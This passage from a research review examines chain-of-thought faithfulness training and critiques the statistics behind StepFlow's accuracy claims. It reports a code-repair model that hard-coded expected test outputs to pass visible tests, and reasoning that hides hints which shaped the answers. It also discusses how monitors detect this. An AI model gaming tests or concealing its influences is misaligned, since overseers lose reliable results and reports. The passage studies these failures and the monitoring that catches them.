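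The second experiment rewarded a 4B Gemma model for repairing code to pass visible tests. Nearly all the solutions eventually passed those tests, but only about 32 percent passed hidden ones, because the model often wrote a table of the expected outputs instead of fixing the bug. After ordinary training, the reasoning almost never revealed this. With CoT Gradient, the update mask or FACT, the reasoning often contained the table, but the gradient mask didn't help. A 12B model showed the same pattern.

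One experiment tested generalization by training a 7B Qwen model on math problems without hints. CoT Gradient and ordinary training gave similar accuracy, and when wrong hints were added later, both models followed them about equally often. During ordinary training, the reasoning became less likely to reflect the hints the model followed. With CoT Gradient, the more lenient measure of disclosure settled at around 90 percent.

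### From dependence to faithfulness

These methods can encourage the conclusion that reasoning becomes more faithful as the answer depends on it more. The argument has three premises:

1. The answer passes through the reasoning positions.
2. What passes through them is what the text says.
3. A reader of the text therefore learns what drove the answer.

A complete mask would guarantee that the answer passes through the reasoning positions, but CASE leaves the options visible, and the models trained by Jia and colleagues run without any mask. Jia and colleagues did test the dependence directly, by altering the professor's guess in either the question or the reasoning and comparing the effects on the answer. During ordinary training, the guess in the question increasingly dominated. With three of their four methods, the guess in the reasoning had about as much effect as the one in the question,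 or more.

Showing that only the content of the text passes through is harder. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, copied the internal vector of a single reasoning token into a run where Llama-3.1-8B had to answer immediately. For 99.5 percent of GSM8K problems, at least one copy led to the right answer, including problems where the written reasoning had gone wrong. This is weaker evidence of unstated solutions than the percentage suggests, because a 150-token chain allows about 2,400 attempts. The model also still had the question and often wrote out a new solution, so the vector may only have prompted it to reason step by step. Random vectors worked in 20.7 percent of the cases where a real one had, so the vectors' content did matter. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible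 in the Chain-of-Thought*, found that irrelevant filler text raised several models' accuracy, though not always through computation about the question. The best way to address these problems is to predict the answer from the text alone, as Viteri and colleagues did, and accept some loss of accuracy.

Even text that fully determines the answer may not reveal what drove it. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes "nudged reasoning", in which a hint that the model never mentions biases many small decisions. For example, the word "Wait" appeared 30 percent less often when the prompt contained a hint. When the experimenters moved the biased reasoning to a prompt without the hint, the model still gave the hinted answer more often, and the effect usually grew gradually as they included more sentences. The written steps therefore carried at least some of the hint's influence. If they carried all of it,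 this reasoning would be faithful by CASE's definition, and masking the question would have no effect.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoid this result in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* by treating causal dependence and completeness as separate requirements. Their definition of completeness is broader than Jia and colleagues' because it requires the reasoning to disclose the critical causes of the answer. They accept that no explanation lists every cause and don't ask for every internal computation, but a hint that changed the answer is surely a cause that a reader would need to know about.

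### What a monitor can learn from the text

People who monitor a model by reading its reasoning need the text to reveal the behavior they are looking for, but they don't need a complete account of the model's computation. The code-repair models still cheated after the modified training, but a reader could now see the table of expected outputs before the model used it. That is more useful to a monitor than a higher dependence score. Greater dependence is useful for a different reason: it makes correcting a mistake in the reasoning more likely to correct the answer.

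When a model doesn't mention an influence, a monitor should not treat that as evidence that the influence was absent. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models questions with six kinds of hints. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged the hint between 39.7 and 89.9 percent of the time. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5 percent of the thinking segments but only 28.6 percent of the final answer texts, so a monitor that reads only the final answer would miss most of them.

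Barez and colleagues recommend that people keep reading the reasoning for monitoring but verify it separately. Without access to the model's internals, a monitor can remove a suspected hint from the prompt, run the model several times, and see whether the answers change. This can show that a hint influenced reasoning that looks sound, but only if the monitor already suspects that hint. Finding an unstated shortcut inside the model requires access to its internals. If a monitor tests a model with CASE's mask in place, the results apply only to the masked model, because without the mask the model can attend to the question again when it answers.

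## Judging whether an accuracy gain means that context was recovered

CASE aims to make answers depend on the reasoning, but the main evidence for StepFlow is higher accuracy. Xu and colleagues treat that gain as support for their diagnosis of why reasoning fails. Their argument has four steps:

1. Wrong traces have weaker links to the question and to earlier reasoning than correct traces do.
2. StepFlow strengthens those links.
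3. Accuracy rises.
4. The weak links therefore caused some of the errors.

The first three statements could all be true and the fourth false.

### Other explanations for the same results

The errors may have caused the weak links, or a third factor, such as trace length, may have caused both. *Medmarks* (2026), a set of medical benchmarks, found that both GPT-OSS models use more tokens on questions they get wrong, and longer traces dilute attention to any one step.

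StepFlow may also help for a reason unrelated to lost context. Choi and colleagues raised a model's AIME 2025 score with random pruning, which can't have restored lost context.

The second step adds little independent evidence. If the floor multiplies the question's attention weights by 7.5, the question's saliency scores rise by the same factor unless the gradients change, even if the model does nothing useful with the extra attention.

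Xu and colleagues concede that they haven't formally proved the causal link, but they claim to have ruled out a generic benefit from disturbing the model. Their evidence is that the two parts of StepFlow help on different benchmarks, the method works best in the predicted layers, and it mostly corrects failures to carry information forward.

### Testing the two parts separately

The researchers tested StepFlow's attention floor (OEB) and the vector it adds at step boundaries (SMI) separately on GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort:

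| Version | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 62.0% | 65.2% | 70.0% |
| OEB only | 64.5% | 66.7% | 74.5% |
| SMI only | 64.0% | 67.2% | 75.0% |
| Both | 69.2% | 70.3% | 79.5% |

On AIME 2025, OEB adds 2.5 points, SMI adds 2.0, and the two together add 7.2. On LiveCodeBench, the separate gains of 4.5 and 5.0 add up to exactly the combined gain of 9.5. OEB and SMI might reinforce each other, for example if steps written with more attention to the question contain better information for SMI to pass on, but of these two results, only the AIME one suggests this.

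The claim that the two parts help on different benchmarks depends on half-point differences. OEB scores half a point higher than SMI on AIME 2025 and half a point lower on the other two. With 16 attempts at each of 30 problems, half a point is between two and three attempts out of 480.

### Wider bands of layers

Xu and colleagues also extended each part from a quarter of the layers to a third and a half:

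| Layers used by each part | R1-distilled 32B, AIME 2025 | GPT-OSS-20B (low effort), AIME 2025 | QwQ-32B-Preview, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.9% | 39.1% | 40.0% |
| A quarter | 66.7% | 46.5% | 48.0% |
| A third | 64.0% | 44.0% | 45.2% |
| A half | 62.3% | 42.0% | 43.0% |

Scores on GPQA-Diamond fell in the same order for all three models, which suggests that extending the intervention toward the middle of the network hurts performance. But each wider band contains the narrower one, so the experiment also changes how much intervention the model receives. The results would look the same if any intervention of this kind helped in small amounts and hurt in larger ones.

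A better test would keep the number of layers fixed and change which layers are used. OEB could run in the middle or top quarter of the layers, or the two parts could swap places. *METER*'s blocking experiment, which compared separate groups of layers, comes closer to this design. Testing an eighth of the layers would also help, since the scores were still rising as the band narrowed.

### Random step boundaries

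The most informative control came from a robustness test on GPQA-Diamond. It replaced the detected boundaries between steps with random positions.

| Boundaries | R1-distilled 32B | GPT-OSS-20B (medium effort) | QwQ-32B-Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| No StepFlow | 62.1% | 65.2% | 58.1% |
| Detected boundaries | 64.5% | 70.3% | 63.3% |
| Shifted by 3 tokens | 64.0% | 69.5% | 62.7% |
| Random positions | 62.5% | 66.8% | 59.5% |

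Using random boundaries removed between two thirds and five sixths of the gain. Xu and colleagues describe this as robustness and write that accuracy fell by at most 2.0 points, but it fell by 3.5 points for GPT-OSS and 3.8 for QwQ. The larger losses support their case, because they suggest that adding a vector at arbitrary positions doesn't improve accuracy.

OEB needs only the borders between the question, the thinking and the summary, so random step boundaries should affect only SMI. With random boundaries, GPT-OSS scores 66.8 percent, almost the same as the 66.7 percent for OEB alone, so SMI seems to contribute nothing in that case.

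This doesn't show that SMI works by preserving content. A random span also consists of recent reasoning, so its average should carry roughly as much earlier context as the average of a real step. The timing may matter more, because the direction of the reasoning is still open at the start of a new step. Adding a small vector there could change that direction, whereas adding one in the middle of a formula might only be disruptive. To separate timing from content, researchers could keep the real boundaries and add a vector of the same size from a different problem.

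The reported GPQA-Diamond scores for GPT-OSS are also inconsistent. When the researchers varied the strength of SMI, the model scored between 67.5 and 68.1 percent. The strengths they tested included the one used in the main experiments, but none of these scores matches the 70.3 percent reported for complete StepFlow or the 67.2 percent for SMI alone. If the correct figure for StepFlow is about 68 percent, random boundaries lower GPT-OSS's score by little more than a point.

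### The count of corrected errors

The third reason concerns the kinds of error that StepFlow corrected. Xu and colleagues report that it fixed failures to carry information forward at five to seven times the rate of conceptual errors. But they compared the number of corrections of each kind without adjusting for how common each kind was originally. If 80 percent of the original errors had been failures to carry information forward and 10 percent had been conceptual, a method that corrected errors at random would fix about eight times as many of the first kind.

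The number of cases is also unclear. The paper refers to all 60 AIME problems that the unmodified models failed and StepFlow solved, but the 2024 and 2025 exams have only 60 problems in total. The unmodified 32B model solved 64 percent of these in an average attempt, and StepFlow's net gain was about four problems. The 60 cases may be individual attempts instead of problems, so several could involve the same problem.

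### How much the scores could vary by chance

For GPT-OSS on AIME 2025, the paper gives 95 percent confidence intervals of 58.0 to 66.0 without StepFlow and 65.2 to 73.2 with it. We'd expect intervals of about 4 points either way from 480 independent problems, but the test has 30 problems with 16 attempts at each, and repeated attempts at an easy problem mostly succeed. *The Price of Thinking* (2026), which measures reasoning effort on AIME problems, warns that repeats "never convert 30 items into 150 independent problems".

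Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise from sampling different answers to the same question from the noise due to the choice of questions. With *n* problems and *K* attempts at each, the standard error of the average score is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{problems}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}}{K}\right)}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{problems}}$ is the variance in difficulty between problems, and $\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}$ is the average variance between attempts at the same problem. More attempts per problem reduce only the second term.

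Suppose a model solves 15 of the 30 problems 95 percent of the time, 7 of them 50 percent of the time, and 8 of them 10 percent of the time. Its average score is 62 percent. Scores on single runs would have a standard deviation of about 6 points, close to the 5.9 that *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports for an R1-distilled model on AIME 2025. Averaging 16 runs reduces the standard deviation to 1.5 points. But as an estimate of how the model would do on other problems of this kind, the average has an interval of about 13 points either way. *STEPS* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models, resampled whole problems and got an interval of that width, from 54.2 to 80.4 around a score of 67.5 percent.

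Intervals this wide don't make StepFlow's gain meaningless, because both versions of the model faced the same problems. A paired comparison uses the difference $d_i$ between the two versions on each problem, so most of the variation in difficulty cancels out. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard error:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(d_i-\bar d\right)^2}$$

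In the example, if StepFlow's true effect varies between problems with a standard deviation of 10 points, the paired interval is about ±5.5 points. The combined gain of 7.2 points would then be significant, but the separate gains of 2.5 and 2.0 points would not be, and neither would the apparent reinforcement between the two parts.

Xu and colleagues write that they made paired comparisons, but they publish only separate intervals for the modified and unmodified models. Pairing also requires the unmodified model's result on every problem. Some of their scores for that model seem to come from earlier papers, and published averages don't include results for each problem. Zhu and colleagues recommend rerunning the unmodified model under identical conditions. In their reruns of the 32B distilled model, individual AIME 2025 scores ranged from 43 to 70 percent.

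The gain on LiveCodeBench is statistically stronger. The two intervals, 65.5 to 74.5 and 75.5 to 83.5, don't overlap, and their widths are consistent with a test of about 400 problems. The models attempted each problem once, so repeated attempts can't distort the intervals.

### Voting between two answers

StepFlow takes more computation per token, so Xu and colleagues compared it with other ways to spend extra computation. These are the averages over AIME 2024 and 2025 for the 32B distilled model:

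| Method | Computation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 1.0× | 63.8% |
| Longer reasoning | 1.35× | 65.0% |
| StepFlow | 1.35× | 70.6% |
| Vote between 2 answers | 2.0× | 66.5% |
| Vote among 4 answers | 4.0× | 68.5% |
| Vote among 8 answers | 8.0× | 70.2% |

StepFlow comes out well, but the score for two answers shouldn't be possible with ordinary voting. Two answers either agree or tie. If each is correct with probability *p* and the system breaks ties at random, the chance of a correct result is

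$$p^2 + \tfrac12\cdot 2p(1-p) = p$$

Voting between two answers therefore can't raise expected accuracy, but the paper reports gains of 2.7 points here, 2.5 for GPT-OSS and 3.2 for QwQ. Adding a second answer to StepFlow also raised its score for all three models.

The paper doesn't describe how ties were broken. Perhaps some attempts ended without an answer and the system used the other attempt's answer. If a share *m* of attempts have no answer, expected accuracy rises from *p* to *p* + *pm*, and the 2.7-point gain would require *m* to be about 4 percent.

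In that case, StepFlow might also have improved accuracy by helping more attempts finish within the 32,768-token limit. For example, extra attention to the question could have reduced repetition. Finishing more attempts would be a real benefit, but it would not mean that the model had recovered a forgotten result. Reporting trace lengths and the number of unfinished attempts would help show whether this happened.

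### The methods used for comparison

Xu and colleagues compared StepFlow with five other methods across six benchmarks and six model settings. Of the 180 scores for the other methods, 179 were higher than the unmodified model's. The five methods may all be effective, but we'd also see this pattern if the unmodified scores came from a less favorable setup.

Some of these small changes produce surprisingly large gains. One method, adapted from *START*, adds a sentence to the prompt suggesting that Python might be useful, although the model has no Python tool. This raised the 7B distilled model's score on GPQA-Diamond from 49.1 to 56.6 percent, compared with 57.6 for StepFlow. Prompting the model to plan first raised scores by an average of 3.0 points across all benchmarks and settings, compared with 5.4 for StepFlow. StepFlow's average lead over the best of the five methods in each case was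 2.2 points.

For the comparison with Few-shot Attention Intervention (FAI), the method of Yan and colleagues, the researchers added four worked examples to every prompt because FAI suppresses tokens in such examples. DeepSeek-AI reports that worked examples consistently made R1 perform worse, and they may have the same effect on the distilled models. Without a run that includes the examples but not FAI, we can't tell what effect FAI itself had.

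FAI may not have been active. The threshold that Xu and colleagues print may be a misprint, but if the code used it as printed, FAI never blocked anything, and its scores are just those of models given four worked examples.

The method listed as "activation steering" is PASTA, which rescales attention weights. Activation steering normally means adding a vector to a model's internal activations, which is closer to what SMI does. The comparison therefore includes no other method that adds a vector. The paper doesn't specify which text PASTA emphasized. The researchers chose PASTA's attention heads using traces from AIME 2024, which was also one of the test sets.

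### A test protocol

A stronger test would vary what the intervention restores while keeping the size of the disturbance the same. ATAR's comparison of planning with and without steering is a simple example of isolating one ingredient. For StepFlow, these four tests would help most:

| Test | If recovered context explains the gain | If something else does |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee attention to unrelated text as long as the question | Little or no gain | About the same gain |
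| At real step boundaries, add a vector of equal size from another problem | SMI's gain disappears | SMI's gain remains |
| Without StepFlow, write the question or a needed earlier result out again | A similar gain on the same problems | Little gain, or a gain on different problems |
| With StepFlow on, block shallow attention to one fact the problem needs | StepFlow adds much less | StepFlow adds about as much as before |

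In the first test, the unrelated text should appear next to the question in the context of every version, including the unmodified one. Otherwise the extra text could itself change the score.

Restating text doesn't test attention alone, because it also lets the model reread the text. But if StepFlow and restatement help on the same problems, that would suggest the models were missing the restated information. Restatement is also simpler than StepFlow, so it would be useful to know whether it improves accuracy as much.

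The blocking test also needs a run without StepFlow, because hiding a needed fact would lower accuracy with or without it. The block should cover only the layers where OEB acts, because if it made the problems unsolvable, StepFlow's gain would disappear whatever had caused it.

The diagnosis can also be tested without a new intervention. If weak links cause errors, StepFlow should help most on problems where the unmodified model's links were weakest. Researchers could measure the links in one set of attempts and the gains in another, then compare problems with traces of similar length.

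The measurement also needs checking. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which tests whether a model's tendencies have changed, compares two samples from the same model to confirm that the procedure finds no difference. It also includes changes with known effects and sets in advance how small a difference must be to count as none. For StepFlow, the first check would mean running the unmodified model twice and treating one run as the intervention. For the second, researchers could weaken attention to the question until accuracy fell, then see whether OEB restored it. If OEB couldn't repair that loss, it would be an unlikely explanation for gains elsewhere.

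Thirty problems are too few for these comparisons. *KACE* (2026), which tests a way of building prompts for mathematics, made a paired comparison on AIME 2025 with three runs per method. Its method scored higher than every alternative, but the paper does not claim that the differences are statistically significant. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) used 120 AIME problems from four years and also counted how many problems improved and how many got worse, which is more informative than an average alone. One of its modified models did better than the original on 26 of 60 problems and worse on 4. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, 120 problems with 64 attempts each would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a 3-point difference.

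With this many tests, some results will look significant by chance. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for the number of comparisons and resamples whole problems instead of single attempts.

Researchers should choose all settings on problems outside the final test. Xu and colleagues chose SMI's strength on AIME 2024 and then reported results on the same exam. This probably had little effect on the results, since the scores in their sweep varied by only 0.6 points. AIME 2026 would be a cleaner test because all the models they used came out before it.

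Testing newer and larger models would show whether the problem still exists. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) tested models such as GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash on AIME 2026 at several levels of reasoning effort. Varying the effort is also a useful test, because longer traces give a model more chances to lose earlier results, so StepFlow should help more at higher effort. The evidence so far doesn't clearly show this. For GPT-OSS-20B, StepFlow's average gain was 6.6 points at low effort and 4.5 at medium, though the higher scores at medium effort left less room to improve.

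Xu and colleagues didn't test the model at high effort. OpenAI reports that the same model writes over 20,000 tokens per AIME problem on average at that setting. The unmodified model already solves 91.7 percent of AIME 2025 at high effort, so a test there would need harder problems.
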